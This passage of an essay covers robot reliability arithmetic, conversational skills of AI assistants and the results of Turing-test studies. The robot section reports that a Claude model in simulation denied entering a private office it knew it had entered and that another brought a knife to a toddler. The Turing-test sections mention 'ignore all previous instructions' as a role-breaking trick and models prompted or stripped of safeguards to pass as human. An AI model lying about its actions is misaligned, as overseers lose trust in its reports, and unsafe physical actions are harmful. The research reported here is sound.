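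A fair comparison would need the same robot, tasks and scoring. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes such a test for language models in simulation. Each model practises five times on each of ten household and industrial tasks, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes per task.

### How errors add up

If a chore has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole chore, the probability of finishing it is pⁿ.

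| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A robot that looks reliable in a short clip may rarely finish a long job. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen could easily take 30 steps, counting every door and lid.

The formula holds only if the steps are independent, but a step can succeed and still leave the robot badly placed for the next one. In simulation, HALO got through a half-open door 91% of the time and walked to a named object 98% of the time. If these steps were independent, the robot would complete both 89% of the time, but it did so only 71% of the time. It sometimes came through the door facing the wrong way, with the object out of view. In real-world trials of crouching, walking to a box and pushing it, the robot completed 5 of 10 attempts. In three of the five failures, it ended the crouch with its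 head turned away from the box and never saw it. Hu and colleagues suggest teaching the robot to turn around and search.

Recovery can change the arithmetic a great deal. Suppose that after a failed step, the robot has a probability r of noticing the failure and getting back to where it was, and that it can try as often as it needs to. The probability q that it eventually completes the step satisfies

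q = p + (1 − p) · r · q, so q = p / (1 − (1 − p)r)

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, q is about 0.99, and ten steps succeed about 90% of the time instead of 60%. The robot is no more skilful at any single attempt, but it can recover from most of its mistakes. If a mug slips onto a towel, for example, the robot can pick it up again in a few seconds. It still fails on the 1% of attempts where it makes a mistake it doesn't notice or can't undo, such as dropping a mug that shatters on the floor.

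Robots already recover from some errors. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Helix 2.5 video in which the robot failed to grasp the last object and tried again from another angle. HALO's top layer repeats a failed subtask, and Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes a robot that corrects its grip on a package mid-movement. But repeated attempts take time, which matters when a task has a deadline.

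### Autonomy or teleoperation?

A robot folding towels in a video may be controlled by a neural network or by a person in the next room. A human operator would also try again after a failed grasp, or adjust if someone moved the towel halfway through. These reactions show that the robot isn't replaying a fixed routine, but they don't prove that it is autonomous, though viewers often take a clever recovery as proof.

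Better evidence comes from how the developers ran the demonstration. They should state that nobody controlled the robot, count every intervention and explain what the people nearby did. In the Helix 2.5 tidying video, for example, a person handed the robot the basket. Knowing where the computing happens also helps. HALO can run entirely on the robot's onboard computers, and 周 reports that its demonstration was offline. Cutting the internet connection rules out a distant operator but not one with a local radio link, so an outside observer who can inspect the equipment and its logs provides stronger evidence.

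Even when a robot is autonomous, sped-up or selected video can mislead viewers. Huh and colleagues label their clips, and the clip of HomeBody taking an object from a drawer runs at 14 times normal speed before slowing to 4 times. Figure released about four hours of video from its 30 homes. This is probably a selection, because the 237 successful trials alone would last almost six hours at a minute and a half each, roughly the length of one tidying run.

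A fully autonomous robot may still be working in a room where it was trained. Physical Intelligence points out that developers often collect training data in the place where they film the robot. Earlier versions of Helix could unload a dishwasher without an operator, but Figure had trained them on data from the places where they would work. Judging whether a robot would cope in the couple's kitchen therefore requires knowing where it was trained, as well as whether a person was controlling it.

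### Robots at work and the sceptics' case

Humanoid robots have real jobs, mostly in places that change little. Figure 02 worked at BMW's car factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it handled more than 90,000 parts and contributed to over 30,000 vehicles. The investment research firm Sacra, in *figure ai*, reports that Figure has since deployed 40 of its newer Figure 03 robots there. This work is better evidence of endurance than any demonstration, but repeating the same few movements is weak evidence of generality. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that the home may nevertheless be their first destination.

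Sceptics doubt that home robots have the sense of touch they need. A person can find a mug at the back of a cupboard by feel and tighten their grip when it starts to slip. HALO relies largely on vision, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that once an object leaves the camera's view, the robot has no signal that it is still there. Better hardware may partly solve this problem. Figure 03 has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams, and the Helix 02 network uses both.

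Dexterity is a more serious difficulty. 机器之心 reports that Astra, controlling a robot arm, put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Putting a coffee pod in its holder is more like the puzzle task than the block task. Astra had no special training for robots, so a specialised model might do better, although *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which Astra beat leading vision-language-action models at handling objects. Even successful robots can be slow. Helix 2.5 took more than five minutes to fold four towels. Karen Liu, a Stanford professor and one of HomeBody's developers, told Science Friday that conversation feels impressive but is "actually the easiest part".

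A robot's safety near people depends on both its body and its choices. Figure 03 weighs 61 kilograms, and a walking robot can't just freeze mid-stride when a child runs in front of it, because it may fall on the child. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University says in *CMU, Meta Develop New Framework That Allows Humanoids To Learn Independently* (CMU Robotics Institute) that humanoids must recover gracefully from unexpected events to work safely around people. A stable wheeled base, like the assistant's, reduces the danger of falling but not of a hard shove or a dropped kettle.

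A model that behaves well in conversation may also behave badly when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then with a simulated robot. The models almost always gave safe written answers. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so failure rates in a real home would differ. But the results do mean that the couple couldn't judge how safe the assistant would be in the kitchen by asking it questions.

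## Interacting with people

A machine can speak fluent English and still be hard to work with. Suppose one of the owners, on her way out, asks the assistant to invoice a client called Harris, but the business has two clients of that name.

| What happens | Ability needed |
|---|---|
| The owner says "Send the Harris invoice to" and stops to think for two seconds. The assistant waits. | Taking turns |
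| She found mistakes in the last two invoices, so the assistant works out that she wants to see this one first. | Inferring what someone wants or believes |
| A week ago the assistant offered to copy every invoice to the client's accountant, and she never replied. It doesn't send a copy. | Keeping track of what has been agreed |
| It shows her the wrong invoice. She says "No, the builder", and it finds the right one. | Repairing a misunderstanding |
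| Next month she mentions Harris again, and it asks which one she means before opening anything. | Learning from correction |

### Taking turns

In human conversation, the gap between one speaker and the next is typically about 200 milliseconds. That is too little time to hear the silence and then plan a reply, so listeners must predict when a turn will end. Recent spoken systems can listen and talk at the same time, but many cannot reliably tell a pause from the end of a turn. One model in *D2* (2026) began a reply after 99.2% of finished turns but waited through only 21.3% of pauses. Another system in the same comparison waited through 72.2% of pauses but took more than five seconds to reply.

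Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, argue that the right moment to speak depends on what the other person is doing. Their test has 9,728 episodes, mostly from recordings of English conversations. At least three people labelled each episode by the speaker's intention, such as getting an immediate answer, asking a rhetorical question or holding the floor while thinking. The timing part of the score is, in simplified notation,

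s = 1 − (1/W) ∫ w(t) · [F(t) − M(t)]² dt

F(t) is the share of people who would have started talking by time t. M(t) is 0 until the machine starts talking and 1 afterwards. The weight w(t) makes some moments count more than others, and W is the total weight. Suppose that after a rhetorical question 85% of people say nothing and the other 15% speak after exactly three seconds. The test covers seven seconds, from two seconds before the question ends to five seconds after, and every moment counts equally. A machine that answers after 0.3 seconds scores 1 − (2.7 + 2 × 0.85²)/7 ≈ 0.41, while one that stays silent scores 0.99.

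The full score also covers the length of replies and how much they overlap with the speaker. The best of eleven systems scored 0.47, compared with 0.86 for people. People stayed silent after 74% of rhetorical questions, and the best system after 24%. When a speaker invited a quick "mm-hm", 63% of the time people said it before the speaker had finished, but no system did so more than 14% of the time.

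The systems barely adapted to individuals either. Shamsaie and Modarressi gave each system a profile of the speaker's habits, then swapped it for the profile of someone with opposite habits, and the timing hardly changed. Such a system would treat an owner who pauses to think the same as one who pauses when he wants an answer.

Conversation in groups is harder, and researchers have tested it less. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems and found that they mistook other sounds for interruptions most often in casual talk, where listeners say "mm-hm" a lot. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) uses a test in which a third person talks to the user while the machine is speaking. This is closer to a conversation with both owners in the room, but a full group test would also check whether the machine can identify who is talking to whom. Shamsaie and Modarressi use recordings of meetings, but even their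 test treats them as exchanges between two people.

### Keeping track of what has been agreed

An assistant that remembers its own suggestion about the accountant may later mistake it for the owner's instruction. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this mistake with 160 scenarios set in simulated histories of 18 conversations over several months. In each matched pair of histories, the assistant makes the same proposal and later faces the same situation, but the user accepts the proposal in one history and ignores it in the other. The assistant gets credit only if it acts in the first case and asks in the second, so an assistant that always acts or always asks scores zero.

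None of the 24 combinations of model and memory in the main comparison scored above 0.23, while tossing a coin each time would score 0.25 on average. Giving the model the whole conversation didn't solve the problem, and adding reminders of the agent's proposals often made it worse. With one model and the memory system Mem0, the rate of acting on ignored proposals rose from 26% to 53%. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored proposals that users had ignored, and 86% to 100% of these appeared in the agents' notes as confirmed information or facts about the user.

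Chen and colleagues then added a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. A separate step checks the ledger before any consequential action. With the full history available, these additions raised one model's score from 0.06 to 0.56 and another's from 0.13 to 0.49. The models were small and cheap, so stronger ones may do better without a ledger. Real conversations may also be harder than those tested, because people often accept a proposal without saying so. In a large collection of real chats, users accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't take up another 24.3%.

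### Guessing, repairing and correcting

People often check that they have understood one another by asking a question or repeating a detail. Language models have tended to skip this step. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which dialogue by language models was 77.5% less likely than human dialogue to include such checks. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews studies in which models settled early on a wrong reading of a vague request and then struggled to recover.

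Asking more questions is only a partial remedy. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that people who answer a clarifying question may feel better understood and so check the result less carefully, even if it is still wrong. Some questions also require the assistant to know what a person believes. If a client changes a deadline after one owner has left the call, the assistant should realise that that owner still has the old date in mind. Of the 34 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only two tested whether a model keeps track of who has access to which information.

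Repair begins when someone notices that something has gone wrong. People can correct themselves mid-sentence when speaking, but *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) points out that in text chat, often the only option is for the other party to ask after the message arrives. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, paired people with AI partners on a joint task. They expected more clarification when the partners couldn't see the same view, since errors would be harder to spot. Instead, both sides made less effort, apparently because the AI often failed to clarify even when asked.

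A good partner must also resist mistaken corrections. If the owner says a correct total is wrong, the assistant should show her the calculation instead of changing the total. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tests for this by mixing misleading corrections with valid ones, and reports unreliable behaviour over several turns.

An apology also doesn't prove that a model has learned anything. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares how often models acknowledge a correction with how often they act on it. The overall difference was modest for the two Gemini 2.5 models it reports on, and one of them revised its work slightly more often than it acknowledged the correction. The gap was clearest in coding, where later work builds on an early assumption. Those models are now old, but the distinction still matters to the couple, who need the assistant to change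 the invoice as well as apologize.

### Kismet

A machine that learns from people needs people who are willing to teach it. Cynthia Breazeal at MIT designed Kismet, a robot head with childlike features and a babbling voice, to make people want to do so. According to Discover (1998), she gave it drives to satisfy, like a baby's, and a face that showed how well things were going. It looked happy when it saw people, and its ears and eyelids drooped when it showed disgust.

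These cues helped to control the lesson. If someone waved a toy too vigorously, Kismet could look annoyed or frightened, and the person would tend to ease off. If it looked interested, the person had a reason to continue. In *Toward sociable robots*, Breazeal explains that Kismet regulated its exchanges in this way to avoid being overwhelmed or under-stimulated. According to Proudfoot, people used baby talk with Kismet, mirrored its expressions and apologised for disturbing it.

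Kismet was much better at attracting teachers than at learning from them. Discover wrote that it "isn't really learning yet", and in Time's *The Machine Nurturer* Breazeal hoped that Kismet would one day hear a toy's name and later ask for the toy by name. Proudfoot doubts that Kismet even smiled, because a smile belongs to a wider pattern of behaviour, such as greeting friends but not enemies, and Kismet had only the facial shape. People's warm reactions therefore showed that its cues were effective, but not that it understood people.

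### Learning from strangers

Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, built an agent that had to get people to answer and then learn from what they said. Over eight months, it asked 236,000 questions about photos that people had posted publicly on Instagram. It worked in a loop:

1. The agent looks at a photo and generates a question, such as what kind of flowers are in a vase.
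2. Crowd workers check that the question isn't offensive, and the agent posts it as a comment.
3. A program checks whether any reply contains an answer.
4. The answers train the agent's vision model, and the record of which questions got answers trains its choice of questions.

The agent chose questions to maximise a reward with two parts,

R = α · R_interaction + (1 − α) · R_knowledge

R_interaction estimates how likely people are to give a useful answer, R_knowledge measures how uncertain the vision model's answer is, and α sets the balance between them. A question about the time of day might score 0.9 for interaction but 0.1 for knowledge, because the model can already answer it. A question about whether some tools suit left-handed people might score 0.1 and 0.9. If α is 0.5, both questions total 0.5. A question about the flowers that scores 0.7 on both parts totals 0.7, so the agent asks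 that one.

The share of questions that got informative answers rose from 22% to 33%, and the agent collected about 70,000 replies. Its accuracy on 50,104 separate test questions rose from 18.13% to 39.44%. (The paper's abstract reports a 112% improvement, but these figures imply about 118%.) Training on the same number of examples from existing datasets raised accuracy only from 11.24% to 17.45%, perhaps partly because the test questions, like the agent's, were about social media photos.

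Two other agents show why both parts of the reward mattered. One, rewarded only for gaining knowledge, asked long, difficult questions. It got about 30,000 replies to almost 275,000 questions, and its accuracy levelled off at 31.4%. The other, rewarded only for getting answers, had the highest response rate, but it kept asking about colours and times of day, and its vision model didn't improve. A third agent used both rewards but chose its words from the whole vocabulary, without the original agent's learned shortcut for producing humanlike questions. Its questions became incoherent, and Krishna and colleagues stopped it when its response rate fell to 6%.

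The successful agent learned what Instagram users in general will answer, which is less than learning what one person wants. It asked each person only one question, so it never had to hold a conversation or clear up a misunderstanding. It also learned to ask fewer "why" questions because people tended not to answer them, although the answers might have taught it a lot. It was wrong on about 60% of the test questions, even though people vetted everything it posted.

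The method hasn't become the usual way to train AI. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey published two years later, found that social learning techniques had succeeded mostly on fixed datasets. Pre-training on human text doesn't involve asking people questions, but the survey also counts it as social learning because the model imitates people.

### Robots and agents among the public

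Some developers now take robots out to meet people. In October 2026, Faraday Future showed an $89,000 humanoid to visitors in a Brooklyn park. A person controlled it remotely while the developers collected data, according to IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026). Any social skill it showed was therefore at least partly the operator's. Japan Today's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* reports that in December a humanoid called Futurist, at the same price, walked down a packed Fifth Avenue without bumping into anyone. Many onlookers silently filmed its attempts to answer questions, according to Noovo Info's *Un robot humanoïde dopé à l’IA tente de séduire des New-Yorkais sceptiques* (2026). Neither outing was a controlled test, and the filming doesn't show that the robot answered well.

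Software agents reach far more people. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026). Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026).

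These numbers measure demand, not social skill. They include people who opened an account and gave up after a day, and those who stay may do so only because the agent saves them an hour of shopping. Users can also make up for an agent's weaknesses by spelling out every request and checking every result. To measure social skill, the companies could report how often their agents act on proposals that users never accepted, or how often users have to repeat a correction.

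### Which abilities need a model of people

A model of people, in this sense, is anything inside a machine that predicts what a person wants, knows or will do. Krishna and colleagues' agent had a crude one that estimated whether Instagram users would answer a question.

Inferring what someone wants or believes requires a model of that person by definition. The other abilities require one only in part. A machine can often take its turn by listening for falling pitch and a finished sentence, but telling a rhetorical question from a real one requires some knowledge of the speaker. Recording an explicit yes in a ledger takes no insight into people, but deciding whether "fine, whatever" counts as a yes does. A correction such as "No, the builder" is easy to act on, while a vague "that's not right" requires a guess about what the owner expected to see. A machine can store a correction word for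 word, but it has to understand why the owner made it to work out where else it applies.

Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, favour machines that learn from people by understanding their minds over ones that copy outward signs such as smiling. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, argues that rich, humanlike interaction depends on "virtual bargains", roughly the agreements people would reach if they stopped to discuss the matter. For example, the owners of a business may never tell their machine assistant not to discuss one client's debts with another, but they would certainly agree to that rule if it asked. Both proposals require the machine to understand people, which is different from convincing them that it is human.

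None of the five abilities requires people to mistake the machine for a human. People taught and comforted Kismet although it was plainly a metal head. Krishna and colleagues found no significant difference in response rates when their agent identified itself, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The agent's comments began "We are a computer science research project", so some users may have thought that a human researcher was asking. People might still trust a machine less, or explain less to it, once they know what it is. That could give the assistant fewer lessons, but it could still wait while the owner thinks and find the right Harris when she says "No, the builder".

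## What indistinguishable from a human means, and which tests machines have passed

Whether a machine is indistinguishable from a human depends on which human it is compared with, who judges, the channel they use and the time allowed. If the couple's assistant tried to pass for a human bookkeeper, it might fool a client in a two-line email, but it would never fool the owners, who see it roll into the kitchen every morning.

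The same model can pass under one set of conditions and fail under another. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues had people read finished conversations and label the speakers. Averaged over nine models, the readers recognised machines only 47% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was harder to recognise than most. But when judges questioned GPT-3.5 and a person live through a phone app, they identified the person every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because the model handled personal questions badly, answered technical chemistry questions with suspicious ease, and sometimes identified itself as an AI when refusing an unsafe question. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with Meta's LLaMa 3 and disabled its safeguards, the judges began to make mistakes.

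Some tests have only two parties, a judge and one partner who is either a person or a machine. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a two-party game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes each. They were right about their partner 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when it was a bot. The bots therefore passed in 40% of their games, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same players judged real people to be human. A player who called everyone human would pass every bot. In a three-party test like Turing's, the judge has to choose between a machine and a person, so a tendency to answer "human" doesn't help the machine.

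### Harnad's levels

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad grades tests by how much of a person the machine has to match. *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2001) describes five levels, from t1 to T5. The small t in t1 stands for "toy", and each level from T2 upwards includes the ones below it.

| Level | What the machine must match | What could still give it away |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess | A question about anything else |
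| T2 | Everything a person can do by exchanging written messages | A task that needs a body |
| T3 | Everything a person can do in the physical world as well | A look inside |
| T4 | The internal workings of a human body and brain | An analysis of the materials |
| T5 | Every physical property that anyone could detect | Nothing |

T2 is the usual Turing test, which Harnad calls the pen-pal version. By his standard, the machine must be able to correspond with many people for a lifetime. He considers fooling 70% of judges once scientifically meaningless. He also doubts that a computer without senses could pass T2, because a pen pal might enclose a blue object with a letter and ask what the machine thinks of it.

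T3 adds whatever people can do with their bodies, including facial expressions and perhaps blushing. A machine doesn't have to look human to pass, but the assistant would fail because its wheels can't climb stairs. Harnad distinguishes the top three levels by imagining nine friends of forty years who all turn out to be artificial. All nine cry when hurt. Three don't bleed (T3), three bleed the wrong kind of blood (T4), and three are made of the same biological molecules as everyone else (T5). Harnad thinks T3 is the right level for judging whether a machine has a mind.

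### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The best-known test of current chatbots is conducted in writing. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026, a year after a preprint. In the test, an interrogator sees a split screen with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and types to both for up to five minutes. No message can exceed 300 characters, and the machine's replies arrive after a short delay based on their length. The interrogator then decides which of the two is human and explains why.

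Turing predicted that around the year 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* points out that these figures were not part of his criterion.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. This produced 1,023 games. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

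The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1, and ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to talk like a psychotherapist. ELIZA follows rules that match a keyword and turn the user's words into a question, without understanding them. It might answer "I am worried about my tax return" with "How long have you been worried about your tax return?"

Each language model received written instructions, called a prompt. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied background facts such as recent news. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. The table shows the win rates, where 50% means that interrogators chose the machine as often as the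 person.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 won twice as often when its prompt gave it a character to play. The people who wrote that prompt arguably deserve part of the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. That is a fair defence of the result, since the interrogators still couldn't pick out the person. But the basic prompt had already given the models their goal, and they didn't work out for themselves what sort of person would be convincing. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem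 More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen also distinguishes being able to appear human from figuring out how to.

Five minutes is little time to identify a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 15-minute games. It had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, with a median of 44 messages per game. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then, and was given the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

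Strictly speaking, a win rate of 73% means that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable. An interrogator who knew about the result and reversed every verdict would have correctly identified the person 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen answer that if two people competed as witnesses, one of them might also regularly seem more human because of her personality or the way she writes. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. The game directly measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and some machines now fit that idea better than most people do.

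### Which questions worked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. In 19% they simply asked whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had expected them to ask about chess and arithmetic.

Interrogators were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because the models had trained on so much writing about both. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making a chatbot drop its role. Few interrogators tried either approach, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

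Interrogators most often based their verdicts on a witness's style of writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and many could give no reason beyond a feeling. Their verdicts were most reliable when they considered how directly a witness dealt with questions, or when they decided that a witness was human because the witness didn't know something. To pass as human, a modern model has to avoid displaying much of its knowledge, like the player in Turing's sample exchange who gets a sum wrong.

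Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. Its 23% score therefore came partly from people's expectations of chatbots, as well as from carelessness or gullibility.

The undergraduates did better than the Prolific group with almost every kind of question. They may have benefited from sharing a campus with the human witnesses, since they could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch. If someone impersonated one of the couple by email, the other would have the same advantage over a stranger in detecting it. People who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at spotting them.

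### The problem of proving no difference

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argue that the imitation game is a badly designed experiment. They point out that psychology students learn never to set up an experiment that counts detecting nothing as success. If a judge finds no difference between a machine and a person, there may be none, or the judge may not have looked hard enough. Turing's rules don't specify how clever or well informed the judge must be. The search for differences also has no natural end, because each new discovery about how people talk gives a judge something else to check.

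LLaMa-3.1's result with the undergraduates shows what is at stake. With the persona, it won 49 of 108 games, or 45.4%. The usual approximate 95% interval for a proportion p̂ from n games is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = 0.454 ± 1.96 √(0.454 × 0.546/108) ≈ 0.454 ± 0.094

so the data are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. The interval includes 50%, which is why Jones and Bergen count this as a pass. It also includes 40%, at which the undergraduates would find the person in six games out of ten. With 108 games, a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would miss a machine with a true win rate of 40% about a third of the time. "No difference detected" is therefore a weaker claim than "equal".

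A researcher who wants to show near-equality has to set the allowed margin in advance. If the margin is five percentage points either way, the whole confidence interval for the machine's win rate must lie between 45% and 55%. Even a machine that won exactly half its games would need to play about 385 of them to get an interval that narrow.

Jones and Bergen answer this objection with the ELIZA control. If the undergraduates had guessed at random, ELIZA would have won about 30 of its 60 games with them, but it won only 11. The interrogators were therefore paying attention, and the experiment could detect a difference between a machine and a person. This rules out the worst version of the objection, but the test could still have missed a smaller difference, because ELIZA is such a poor imitator that a test can easily expose it without being able to detect subtler faults. A stronger control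 would be a machine only slightly worse than a person.

The objection doesn't apply to GPT-4.5's result, which doesn't depend on a failure to find a difference. GPT-4.5 won 74 of 107 games with the undergraduates, and the confidence interval, about 60% to 78%, is entirely above chance. The undergraduates did detect a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human, but they took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

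Hayes and Ford also complained that the imitation game counts only complete success and so can't measure progress. Win rates largely fix this, since they put ELIZA (23%) and LLaMa-3.1 (56%) on one scale. But win rates change as people get used to machines. At the Loebner competition, an annual Turing test contest that began in the 1990s, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs. Today's judges have had far more practice with chatbots, and a prompt full of 2025 slang may not fool them for long.

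### Differences that judges miss

Hayes and Ford's question of how hard the judge looked now has a partly experimental answer. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a judge might fail to tell a machine's text from a person's. The texts may be so alike that no judge could do better than chance, or they may differ in a way that this judge overlooks.

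Their experiment, released in October, used written answers instead of live chat. Each of 3,824 people read a short story that involved something like irony or a misunderstanding, followed by two answers to a question about one of the characters. A person had written one answer and a GPT model the other, and both were correct. Some judges had to find the machine's answer and others the person's. The same models also acted as judges. Zhao and colleagues scored them all by

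d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often judges said "first" when the answer they were looking for came first, F is how often they said "first" when it came second, and z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing scores 0. The maximum here is about 2.6, because only four judges saw each arrangement of a pair and the standard correction for small samples limits the score.

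| Judge | Text by | Finding the machine's answer | Finding the person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People did worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4, though still better than chance. GPT-5 did much better than people on the same texts. (GPT-4's negative score means that it was usually wrong. When asked for the person's answer, it tended to choose the longer one, which was usually its own.)

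The answers contained cues that people could have used. A simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors separated people's answers from GPT-4's with about 98% accuracy, and from GPT-5's with about 92%. GPT-5's text was more human than GPT-4's, but it still had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors than people's. Many people still relied on length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers but did not distinguish GPT-5's. When asked to find the machine's answer, frequent chatbot users relied more on the features that still distinguished GPT-5.

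This makes it risky to conclude from a judge's failure that there are no clues to find. The experiment doesn't show that Jones and Bergen's games contained similar clues, because nobody had told GPT-5 to imitate a person. A persona that called for slang and occasional typing errors might remove the most obvious clues. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) allows a more direct check by turning 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's dialogues into a test for automated judges. AI judges can also perform poorly. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports on a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

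Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could tell human eye movements from a computer's predictions of them, but the judges were clearly poor at the task. They labelled only half of the computer's eye movements correctly, and they also scored 50% when the researchers, as a check, showed them identical eye movements over different pictures. The judges could spot grossly abnormal patterns, such as an eye that never moved, but most people have no experience of reading eye movements, so fooling them was not much of an achievement.

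### Experts, longer tests and bodies

Zhang and colleagues also recruited 33 AI experts to judge captions, word associations and finished conversations. The experts were better than other people at recognising machine answers, but not human ones. Ordinary judges improved only slightly after practice with feedback, and the improvement could have been due to chance. Most of the models were old and the experts judged fixed answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well an expert could do in a live conversation with a current model. Jones and Bergen say researchers still need to try variations such as using experts in AI or psychology as judges, offering cash incentives and allowing practice.

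Newer, small-scale tests have extended the result to Finnish and to group discussions. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finnish, which has far less text to learn from than English. Only 36 people completed the test. If each gave one verdict, a win rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which every participant was also a judge. People sometimes mistook models for humans, though traces of a human author remained recognisable.

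By Harnad's standard, none of these results reaches T2. They go far beyond a t1 fragment, because the interrogator could ask about anything, but the longest games lasted 15 minutes and T2 requires a lifetime. The evidence is mixed on whether more time helps the interrogator. LLaMa 3 became easier to detect over more exchanges in Zhang and colleagues' live test, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators did better against LLaMa-3.1 in the longer of their five-minute games. Yet LLaMa-3.1 won just as often when every game lasted 15 minutes. It would be harder to pass a test of several hours, such as the one that will settle a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. A correspondence of several years would also expose the memory weaknesses that make today's agents forget an old request or treat an ignored proposal as an agreement.

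Speech gives a machine more ways to fail than typing does. Jones and Bergen hid the models' speed by delaying their typed replies, but a listener on the phone can also judge the timing of each reply. Shamsaie and Modarressi found that spoken systems still time their replies much less naturally than people do, so a client who talks to the assistant by phone may notice something odd that he would have missed in an email. Video would add a face whose expressions have to fit the words.

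T3 is much further off. Robots still fail at many ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes, so they can't yet do everything a person can do with a body, whatever they look like. T4 and T5 would require an artificial brain that works internally like a human one, but current robots use computer chips and electric motors.

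## Whether intelligence requires being indistinguishable from a human

A machine that fails one of these tests may still be intelligent, and the argument for saying so is short.

1. Intelligence is an ability to solve problems and to learn, over a range of tasks.
2. Something can have that ability and still do things in ways that people don't.
3. A judge who knows how people behave can notice those ways.

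An intelligent machine can therefore fail, so being indistinguishable from a human isn't necessary for intelligence.
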